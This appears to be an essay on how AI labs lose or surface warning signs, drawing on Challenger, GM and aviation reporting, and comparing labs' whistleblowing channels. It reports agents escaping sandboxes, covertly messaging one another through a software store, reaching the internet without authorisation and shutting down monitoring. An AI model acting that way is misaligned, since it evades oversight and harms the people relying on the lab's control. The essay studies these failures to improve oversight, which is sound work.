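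Such a system works in three stages. In encoding, people learn one another's areas of expertise and direct new information to the right person. In storage, that person keeps it. In retrieval, someone who needs the information asks for it, sometimes after asking a colleague who is likely to have it. The facts can stay scattered, as on the distributed-knowledge view, but the idea shares the cognitive view's assumption that a fact will still make sense to whoever asks for it.

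Experiments on small groups support the idea. Andrea Hollingshead asked pairs of people to memorise words and rewarded them for the number of different words they remembered together. Couples did better than strangers, apparently because each partner skipped words that belonged to the other's area. Diane Liang and colleagues gave work groups the same training, either together or individually. The groups that trained together later remembered more about the task and made fewer errors. In a follow-up study, groups whose members had trained individually still did worse after a team-building exercise, which suggests that knowing or liking one another better doesn't alone explain the difference.

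The most encouraging result for a large lab comes from Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000). They gave group members a ranking of one another's skills without letting them communicate before the task, and this also improved performance. If accurate information about who is good at what accounts for much of the improvement, a lab can write some of it down instead of waiting for thousands of people to get to know one another. But the groups in the study were small and, unlike labs, had a known task and fixed membership.

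Several things common at fast-growing companies damage transactive memory, and the simplest is hiring. If a lab grows from 1,000 to 2,000 employees in a year and nobody leaves, about three-quarters of all possible pairs of colleagues include someone who joined during that year. The people in those pairs have had less than a year to learn what each other knows.

Turnover removes both the facts and the people who could say where to find them. When OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, their colleagues lost two people they could ask about it, whatever the merits of the dismissals. Seifert and Hutchins point out that Navy navigation teams also lose experienced members all the time. These teams cope because newcomers start with simple jobs and work within sight and hearing of people who can correct them.

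Reorganisation is harder to notice, because the knowledge is still in the company but people send questions to the wrong place. Even modest confusion adds up when people have to pass a question along. If each referral has an 80% chance of being right, a question that needs three referrals reaches the right person only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). At 95% per referral, it gets there about 86% of the time. An up-to-date directory could therefore make a large difference.

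Secrecy between teams can keep people from learning that there is anything to ask about. Labs have good reasons for secrecy, including fear of spies, a concern several OpenAI employees raised with their leaders. A lab can reduce the problem by telling employees who works on a restricted project, or at least whom to contact about it, without revealing what the project has found.

Even a perfect directory helps only someone who has a question, and transactive memory works well for finding experts but much less well for finding witnesses. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could presumably have found out who maintained the software store. To learn about the May sighting, they would have had to ask whether anyone had seen agents use the store this way before, and then find a team that may have had no special expertise in the store and had just happened to be looking.

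Hutchins simulated groups of simple neural networks to test how patterns of communication affect them, and concluded that more communication is not always better. One plausible reason is that people who hear a colleague's explanation before examining the evidence may stop looking for another. If the May team had told the June responders that the message board was a harmless curiosity, the responders might have been even less inclined to stop the run.

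### What each view would have advised before July 2026

The two views would have led to different advice in the weeks before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | Situation | Advice on the cognitive view | Advice on the distributed-knowledge view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and sees forbidden internet access. | Record it where every responder can search, and tell the leaders of incident response. | Talk directly to the people who run the software store and those who train the model. |
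| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym and find agents using the store as a message board. | Search for earlier incidents involving the store before advising on the run. | Call in colleagues from other specialties and ask what they make of it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations. | Give whoever approves the restart one account of everything that has happened at the store. | Bring together the people who handled each incident, and let any of them object. |

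In late May the advice to talk was probably better, because nobody could have known which details to record without consulting both security and alignment specialists. Tsoukas concludes that coordination depends less on people "higher up" collecting more knowledge than on people "lower down" finding ways to connect what they know. A short conversation between an alignment researcher and the engineer responsible for the store might have revealed the problem weeks before it reached any executive.

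By 27 June a written record would have been more useful. The responders may not have known that the May team had seen anything, so they had no reason to call it. But if the May team had written an incident report that named the store, the responders could have found it by searching for that name. The case for a central summary is even stronger for the restart on 7 July, because a few people had to make one decision at a known time.

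Hayek wanted the people on the spot to decide, but he insisted that they also need information about the wider system. The June episode also illustrates why. On-call staff were on the spot, and they advised that the run need not stop. In this case, information about the wider system would have included the May sighting.

On the cognitive view, once the two employees had emailed executives about monitoring, the main thing left to fix was how much attention the executives paid to the warning. Hayek thought that people's local knowledge is useful only if they make the decision themselves or actively take part in it, so on his view the two employees should have had a say in how OpenAI monitored its tests. A lab can't let every worried employee block a release, but it could let the people closest to a run pause it for a day and require them to consult others before restarting it. Some of those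 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, but a day's delay would do fairly little harm.

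## Why observations stay with the people who made them

Whichever view a lab follows, someone who notices something has to tell a colleague or write it down. Research on accidents and workplaces suggests several reasons why this may not happen, or why the information may not spread. The person may not realise that the observation matters. The organisation's structure may keep it from people who would recognise its importance. Employees may think that speaking up is useless or dangerous. The organisation may also have deliberately restricted who can know.

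### Warnings that nobody recognises

The sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into three British disasters and concluded in 1976 that each had been developing for years. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard build up, but people miss or misread them. Then something happens that reveals how the events fit together. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists four groups of reasons why people fail to notice or understand the warning events:

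- They hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a different problem or dismiss complaints from outsiders.
- The situation is complex, and the important information gets lost among everything else.
- The safety rules are out of date or unfamiliar, so nobody notices when someone breaks them.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, and play down a danger as it grows.

One of the three disasters happened in 1968 at Hixon, in the English Midlands, when an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a railway crossing with automatic barriers. Eleven people died. The crossing gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the transporter needed about a minute to get across. The crew had been worrying about the overhead electric wires, a real danger but not the greatest one. Turner called such a problem a decoy. The haulage company had written to the railway after a near miss at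 another crossing, but the railway had dismissed its concern.

In July 2026, a flaw in the software store may have distracted OpenAI's responders from asking why agents were using the store to talk to one another. The flaw was urgent and fixing it was an obvious job, so the question was easy to overlook.

Staff may also see no reason to report a problem if they track only an overall rate, because it can stay steady while serious cases increase. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

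Turner's evidence comes from disasters, which limits what it can prove. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out that investigators study systems that failed but not similar systems that didn't. Most large organisations have probably dismissed a complaint or kept an outdated rule, and few suffer a disaster as a result. Turner's work is therefore more useful for deciding where to look after an accident than for predicting which current oddities will lead to one. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight.

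An organisation can also lose a warning that somebody has understood. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) lists structural obstacles, blind spots and denial of risk among the main ways this happens.

### What the Challenger engineers knew

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three locations joined a conference call about the space shuttle Challenger, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA planned to launch the shuttle the next morning, after an unusually cold night. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold would stop the O-rings from working. These rubber seals kept hot gas from escaping between the sections of each booster. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them. It was 36°F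 (2°C) at liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had damaged the O-rings badly, but a launch at 75°F had damaged them too, so temperature didn't seem to explain much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights with no damage. It found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Nobody made this comparison during the call, though the people on it had access to the data.

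During the call, Thiokol asked for a break to discuss the matter privately, and its managers came back with a recommendation to launch. The engineers still objected but didn't say so when the call resumed, so NASA staff at the other two sites didn't know. The NASA officials who gave the final approval had never heard that Thiokol at first advised against the launch, because lower-level NASA managers considered the matter settled at their level and saw no need to pass it on.

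*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published 1996) explains this partly by structural secrecy. NASA divided work among specialised groups, and before each flight their findings went up through a series of reviews, losing more detail at each level. The people at the top could therefore know little about the O-rings without anyone hiding anything.

The reviews also changed how people understood the evidence. When O-rings eroded more than engineers had expected and the shuttle returned safely, reviewers treated the damage as an acceptable feature of the design. Psych Safety explains in a summary of the book that this happened repeatedly, until damage that had once been alarming became normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. A manager who looked up the O-rings before the launch would have found a series of official decisions that they were safe enough to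 fly.

Columbia Magazine gives more weight to pressure from NASA on Thiokol's managers. Both explanations are plausible, and Vaughan's account also includes schedule pressure, but they suggest different remedies. Protecting managers from pressure would have helped them back their engineers, but the officials at the top would still not have learned of the disagreement that way. NASA would also have needed a rule that an objection must go up with the decision, even after somebody has overruled it.

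### One defect, several departments

For about a decade, people in different departments at General Motors knew parts of the explanation for a deadly defect. In 2002 an engineer approved an ignition switch that turned too easily, and GM used it in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models. The weight of a few extra keys could turn the switch from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM linked the switch to at least 54 frontal crashes and more than a dozen deaths, according to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM did not start recalling the cars until February 2014.

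GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. His Senate testimony and his report show who held which piece:

| Who | What they knew | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer responsible for the switch | The switch he approved in 2002 was below GM's specification. In 2006 he authorised a stronger one. | Valukas's testimony doesn't say whether he knew about the airbags. |
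| Engineers dealing with stalling, 2004–05 | The key could slip to "accessory" and stall a moving car. | The airbags would then not deploy. |
| Staff investigating the airbags, from 2007 | Airbags were failing in Cobalts, but the pattern changed with the 2008 models. | The engineer had changed the switch. |
| The committee deciding on a recall, December 2013 | Staff had proposed a recall. | People had died. |

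The engineers working on the stalling problem wrongly considered it an inconvenience to customers, so several committees debated whether any possible fix was worth the cost. If the engineers had known how the problem affected the airbags, they would have recognized it as a safety defect. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, calls it amazing that they did not understand this consequence of their own company's design.

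Outsiders connected the switch to the airbag failures years earlier. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, investigated a 2006 crash that killed two teenage girls. He found the switch in the "accessory" position and the airbags undeployed, then looked up other people's complaints to the government, as MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts. Researchers at Indiana University also investigated the crash and named the switch as one of two possible explanations for the airbag failure. Their report was on GM's servers, but nobody at GM saw it until 2014, according to The Truth About Cars' *Why Isn't NHTSA Sharing The Blame With GM?* (2014). The outsiders had one advantage over GM's specialists because they started with a wrecked car and could ask about anything that might explain it.

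Separation between departments explains the early years better than the later ones. When the engineer authorised the stronger switch in 2006, he kept the old part number, so investigators couldn't tell the two versions apart. He later falsely told them he had never changed the switch. By 2011, GM staff knew that the switch might be to blame, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that the delay could lead to punitive damages. In 2013, an expert working for someone suing GM took the switches apart and proved that they differed. GM took another 10 months to order a recall.

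Some critics doubt that senior managers knew as little as Valukas suggests. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accuses him of leaving out evidence that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect, and calls his report "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". This worry is reasonable because GM commissioned the report. If the critics are right, GM's top managers had enough information to treat the problem as urgent years earlier, even without knowing about the airbags.

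GM's employees had also learned to be careful with words. When the company warned dealers about the switch, it avoided the word "stall" because it was a "hot" word that might suggest a safety problem. In 2008, GM trained some staff not to write certain words and phrases. Several employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. He calls this belief an urban myth, but for many meetings he could find no clear record of who attended or what they decided.

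### Why employees keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, explain how a whole workforce can come to keep quiet. In their account, silence starts with managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers make decisions centrally, give employees few ways to comment on them and respond badly to criticism. Employees compare experiences and come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and isn't worth the effort. New employees can pick up these beliefs from colleagues without having had a concern rejected themselves.

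The article presents a theory and reports no new data. In a 2003 follow-up study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses. The sample was small and the question covered a whole career, so the result is little help in estimating how often employees keep serious concerns to themselves.

A promise not to punish anyone may reassure employees who stay silent out of fear, but it won't help those who think nobody will listen. They need to see that an earlier report changed something. If a company fixes a problem without telling the person who reported it, that person may conclude that the report was ignored.

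Silence is hard to measure because a quiet team may simply have no problems. This problem arose in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Over about six months, trained investigators counted errors by checking patients' records and asking staff, and members of the units completed a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork. Edmondson expected to find fewer errors in the better-led units, but these units tended to have more. Rates across the units ranged from roughly 2 to 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days.

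One possible explanation was that the better-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. To investigate this, a research assistant observed the units and interviewed staff without knowing their error rates or questionnaire results. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. Nurses in the more open units talked about mistakes as something to learn from, while nurses in other units expected a manager to blame them.

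Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each one really made. Some of the well-led units may have made more mistakes because they had sicker patients or more complicated drugs. But the study gives a good reason not to reward teams for reporting few problems. If one team at a lab has 20 incidents and reports 15, while another has 30 and reports 5, a manager who compares the number of reports will praise the second team, and the first may learn to report less.

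Comparisons between labs need the same caution. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's models have been involved in more known incidents of concerning behaviour than any other lab's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, attributes this partly to very poor security and sloppy training. He may be right, but OpenAI has also reviewed millions of runs, and a lab that searched less would know of fewer incidents.

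### What happens at AI labs

The volume of data at AI labs makes it easy to miss a warning. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which generate so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. They also said that the system running the models being evaluated isn't monitored by default. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked.

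These people are anonymous, but OpenAI later reported that it had focused its monitoring on coding work and not on research runs, which supports their account of monitoring. Their claim about volume is also easy to believe. Anthropic had to review 141,006 runs in July 2026. At ten minutes per transcript, reading them all would take one person about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. Under those conditions, most warnings go unnoticed.

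Some staff may also have come to see escapes as normal. The Decoder, citing TIME, quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that staff always tried to close the holes, but that it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do. According to Reuters, models had also shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. This is uncomfortably similar to the O-rings. Fixing a hole after each escape is sensible, but each time nothing terrible follows, the next escape seems less worth reporting. One employee's remark can't show how common this attitude was, but OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations a day or two after repairing the software store is consistent with it.

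The evidence on release pressure is stronger, because New York Times reporters saw messages from the exchange in which OpenAI executives put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring. Two employees also told the reporters that for months the company had dismissed concerns about testing or acted on them too slowly. If many of their colleagues agree, these conditions could lead staff to believe that speaking up isn't worth the effort.

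So far, though, many people at AI labs are speaking up. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who say the gap between AI's power and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. Some may have turned to a journalist because their managers wouldn't listen, while others may have told both their managers and the journalist. News reports can't show how many employees noticed something and told nobody.

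How leaders treat people who bring bad news may affect that number. In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. An employee who saw only that message might have kept quiet about a similar discovery.

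The dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn is a much more serious example, but a disputed one. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with this person, according to *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint. The company fired them a week later. It says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, but the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what sensitive information they had mishandled.

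KJZZ reports that the three warned OpenAI's safety leaders in a letter that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. They have an interest in saying so, and no public survey of OpenAI's staff confirms it. But the firings could have this effect even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because employees who don't know exactly what they're allowed to share may say less than the rules permit, both to colleagues on other teams and to outsiders.

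Google DeepMind's terms have received similar criticism. Anonymous employees told the Washington Post that when they were hired, many of them had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Dozens of staff joined a discussion about it, according to Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian account of the report. One employee said the agreement was meant to intimidate people even if it proved unenforceable. These complaints concern speaking to the public, so they are weak evidence that anyone at DeepMind hesitates to show a worrying transcript to a manager.

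### Compartments and what they cost

Labs also restrict some information on purpose, giving employees access only to what they need for their own work, as armies and intelligence agencies do with secrets. The strongest reason is to protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The lab can't take back a copy of the weights, and anyone who has one and suitable computers can run the model without the lab's monitoring and may be able to train it to stop refusing requests.

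Test results can be dangerous too. If an evaluator finds that a model can design a pathogen or break into a common operating system, the transcript may contain instructions for doing it. Most of the lab's employees don't need to read those instructions, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Events at OpenAI show that the insider threat isn't only theoretical. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express.

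Before that, OpenAI seems to have given staff too much access to information in some areas. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had long worried about how widely information was available. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects, including ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and that the shared code store doesn't contain model weights, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of the Reuters report. Hacktron's break-in could also have exposed everything employees wrote on Slack. If a lab collects all its staff's safety worries in one open channel, an intruder who reaches that channel can learn the lab's weaknesses from it.

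Compartments make related observations harder to connect, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of observations. Suppose a lab has ten compartments, and each observation is equally likely to turn up in any of them. Two related observations will land in the same compartment 10% of the time, and three only 1%. Real observations aren't scattered so randomly, because people in one compartment often work on the same model. But the agents at OpenAI used one software store from many separate runs, so evidence about them could turn up wherever one of those runs was taking place.

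OpenAI's account suggests that people failed to see the significance of the May sighting. There is no public evidence that access restrictions kept it from the people who restarted the evaluations in July. Its significance may have been harder to see because few staff had access to the research model, so few knew what was normal for it.

Restricting a type of information can also hide the risk that safety researchers are worried about. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories. These included model architectures (the designs of the models), which it said had a high risk of leaking. This is understandable, because the designs are valuable to competitors. But the researchers OpenAI dismissed say they had been raising concerns about new architectures that could make models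 both more capable and harder to understand or control. An assessor who can't discuss the design may be unable to judge that risk.

Labs can reduce the harm of restricting information by withholding only the dangerous details and sharing the warning. The sentence "agents have been using the software store to reach the internet" contains no weights, design secrets or working exploit. Responders could have read it in June without learning how the agents did it.

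A lab that has to withhold information can tell people it has done so. Under the terms that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its published reports, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. A lab could treat its internal reports the same way, so that employees at least know when something is missing.

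## Reporting: channels, thresholds and escalation

An employee who is willing to speak up still has to find the right person, and that person has to do something with the news. A reporting system settles in advance several questions that the employee would otherwise have to answer alone:

- What should staff report?
- Who receives the report?
- Does the recipient learn who sent it?
- What protects the sender from punishment?
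- Who has to reply, and how soon?
- What sends the report on to somebody with more authority?

The last of these is escalation. The OpenAI team that saw an agent using the message board in May 2026 may not have thought the sighting needed reporting, or it may have told a manager who had no instruction to pass it on. These two failures would need different fixes.

The answers also affect one another. For example, anonymity protects a sender less when few people could have written the report. Only a small number of staff used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a detailed report about it would have nearly identified the sender.

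### Choosing a threshold

A rule about what to report trades missed signs against false alarms. Suppose that staff at a lab notice 1,010 odd things about its models in a month. Ten are signs of a serious problem and 1,000 are harmless, but nobody knows which are which. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each report, three possible rules might work out like this:

| Staff report | Serious signs reported | Serious signs missed | False alarms | Review time |
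|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever seems slightly suspicious | 9 | 1 | 200 | 104.5 hours |
| Whatever they can't explain | 7 | 3 | 50 | 28.5 hours |
| Only what they think is dangerous | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 hours |

If a lab asks staff to report whatever they can't explain, instead of only what they think is dangerous, it finds three more serious warning signs for 24 extra hours of work, or eight hours each. If it asks for anything slightly suspicious, it finds another two for a further 76 hours, or 38 hours each. Those 38 hours are worth spending if a missed sign could lead to a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

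But a generous rule can lead a lab to find fewer serious signs if it doesn't have enough reviewers. In 60 hours, reviewers could get through only 57% of the 209 slightly suspicious reports. If they took the reports in random order, they would find about five serious signs, compared with seven under the "can't explain" rule. They could do better by spending five minutes on each of the 209 reports, which takes about 17 hours, and the remaining time on the 85 that look worst. A lab that asks its staff for more reports therefore needs to pay somebody to sort them.

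The example assumes that staff can tell roughly how suspicious something is. OpenAI's on-call staff may have misjudged this on 27 June. A lab can rely less on such judgements by listing events that staff must report, whatever they think the explanation is. An agent reaching the internet from a sandbox would be an obvious event to list.

### What aviation and hospitals found

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington, D.C. flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish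 pilots, has run the programme for the FAA as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA reports with their names and contact details. Analysts who know aviation read the reports and can call the senders with questions. They then remove the identifying details and add many of the reports to a public database. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, a person who reported the event to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the violation stays on record. NASA alerts organisations to urgent hazards they can fix, and publishes a monthly newsletter about the reports.

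People in aviation have sent the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) well over a million reports, including around 100,000 in some years, which suggests that they trust it. But we can't tell from the volume how many accidents the reports have prevented, or how common any hazard is, because people choose what to report.

A lab could copy the ASRS's confidentiality more easily than its independence. The ASRS keeps reporters' identities long enough to question them, and this questioning often matters more than the original form. A report made through a lab's own channel usually goes to an employee of the company whose launch it might delay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets AI companies share information about risks, and in 2026 it announced plans to include more outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Unlike the ASRS, which receives reports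 directly from the people who saw something, the Forum connects companies with one another.

Immunity would also help at a lab, but for fewer reports than in aviation. Pilots often report their own mistakes, and an engineer who reports misconfiguring a sandbox is doing the same. But a researcher who sees an agent escape from a sandbox has usually done nothing wrong, and mainly needs someone to take the report seriously.

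Hospitals also adopted incident reporting, partly in imitation of aviation, with less encouraging results. Researchers who checked voluntary reports against patients' records found that the reports had captured only a small share of the harm. Fear explains part of the gap, but staff also often didn't think the harm needed reporting. A nurse may consider a familiar complication of a treatment bad luck. Likewise, an evaluator who has seen several agents get around their restrictions may consider the next case an ordinary nuisance.

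Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, criticises hospitals for counting incident reports instead of learning from them. Managers can easily chart the number of reports, and may treat a rise as success or failure without finding out what happened in any of the incidents. A hospital can then collect far more reports than anyone has time to investigate. Macrae's criticism suggests a lab would do better to investigate a few surprising reports thoroughly and tell staff what it changed as a result.

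The hospital studies also suggest a test that labs could run more easily than hospitals, because much of what their models do is already recorded in transcripts. A lab could search a random sample of transcripts for serious events and check how many of them staff had reported. If the sample contained 40 events and staff had reported 6, the reporting channel would have caught 15% of them. The lab could then ask the people who had read the transcripts of the other 34 whether they missed the event or saw it and thought it unimportant.

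### Wrongdoing and puzzling observations

A single, strictly confidential channel for both wrongdoing and puzzling observations would handle many of the puzzling observations badly. When someone accuses a colleague or the company of wrongdoing, the lab needs an investigator with no stake in the outcome, fair treatment of the accused and strict limits on who can read the report. Someone who reports a puzzling observation may accuse nobody and mainly needs a quick answer from an expert. It also helps if many colleagues can read the report, because one of them may have seen the same thing. An engineer who sees odd network traffic is also unlikely to report it to a hotline for fraud and harassment.

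In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January, OpenAI (2026) partly separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law or company policy and intentionally violating AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's models, products or services could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns during normal work. Those who feel uncomfortable with that, or think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports and lets the team reply without learning who sent them.

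OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, assigns credible allegations to an investigator and normally gives the person who made the report an update within 30 days. It sets no deadlines for safety concerns and says the process for handling them is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

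Asking whether the right people had enough information is a sensible test, and it would have helped with the May sighting. If the team had gone to Compliance, and Compliance had asked whether the leaders of incident response knew about the message board, it would probably have found that they didn't. The test would have done much less for the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring, because Compliance could reasonably have concluded that the right people had already decided the matter.

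Anthropic describes three channels for its staff, and Google DeepMind answered questions about its own in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The main routes at the three labs compare as follows:

| Channel | What staff can report | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: misconduct | Breaches of law or company policy | Wrongdoing |
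| OpenAI: AI safety concerns | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Disagreements about safety decisions, and some puzzles |
| Anthropic: anonymous channel | Possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Wrongdoing |
| Anthropic: concern-sharing forum | Suggestions for safety improvements | Puzzles |
| Anthropic: emergency alerts | Incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services | Urgent misuse |
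| Google DeepMind: whistleblowing policies | Breaches of law or its safety framework, and credible safety concerns that break no rule | Wrongdoing, and some puzzles |

Anthropic's forum, as described, comes closest to a channel for puzzling observations. Anthropic doesn't say who reads it or whether they must answer, and how well it works depends on both. The emergency system doesn't clearly cover a model that misbehaves in an internal test, since no customer is misusing it. In April 2026, an engineer who noticed that Claude was inside a real company's database would have needed to know which of the three channels to use, or have a manager who knew.

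A more specific weakness of the anonymous channel is that someone who thought a decision broke the safety framework could have been complaining to a person who had helped make it. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Under the edition of the framework then in force, the same officer approved relevant decisions to train or deploy models, though few people would have understood the complaint better. AIWI also credits Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how well its internal whistleblowing system works.

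Google DeepMind gave the survey's fullest answers about deadlines. It says it acknowledges a report within 7 days, provides updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses these deadlines, it says, staff may take the matter higher inside the company or to outsiders such as regulators. But the only public document it cited was Google's general code of conduct, and AIWI listed the company among those that had published their policies only in fragments or not at all. Its employees can check these claims more easily than outsiders can.

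None of the channels would obviously have suited the GPT-4o testers. OpenAI's policy invites staff to speak up about something that "feels off", and some of those testers also used the word "off". But the policy's sentence goes on to describe a possible breach of law or policy, or a serious risk to health or safety, and the testers had only a vague impression of a chatbot's manner.

#### Scores for speaking up

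In their December 2025 scoring of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues also rated how well each company supports staff who speak up. They gave 0% if a framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if its provisions were exemplary. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed the scores. Anthropic and G42 each got 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25% and NVIDIA 10%. The other six, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, got 0%.

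Anthropic earned its score with anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score deserves some caution.

The scores are low largely because Stelling and colleagues looked only at each company's safety framework and ignored its other policies. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate, although the policy itself includes that promise. Google DeepMind scored 0% for its framework but described extensive protections in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The scores cover only one document and the survey relies on what companies say about themselves, so neither shows whether a worried evaluator would use a reporting channel.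 That depends more on what happened to the last person who used it.

### What the law requires and protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* describes large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

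According to a summary of the bill on the legislation tracker Plural Policy, an employee may use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. This is a high threshold. A belief that agents were exchanging notes through a software store would probably not have met it in May 2026, even if the employee found the notes disturbing.

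The guarantee also covers only some staff. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes them as responsible for addressing critical safety risks. That description fits an evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities, but may not fit an infrastructure engineer who happens to notice what a model is doing to the network. OpenAI doesn't limit its anonymous line to particular employees, and AIWI urges other companies to follow OpenAI's example.

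The law also requires the company to send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern during an investigation, and to send its officers and directors quarterly reports on whistleblowing. The quarterly reports help combine observations by bringing several concerns before the same readers without anyone having to decide that a particular one deserves their attention. They will be less useful if they include only concerns about catastrophic danger, and three months is a long time to wait in a case like the Hugging Face breach. AIWI found neither requirement in OpenAI's January policy, though OpenAI may meet them in practice.

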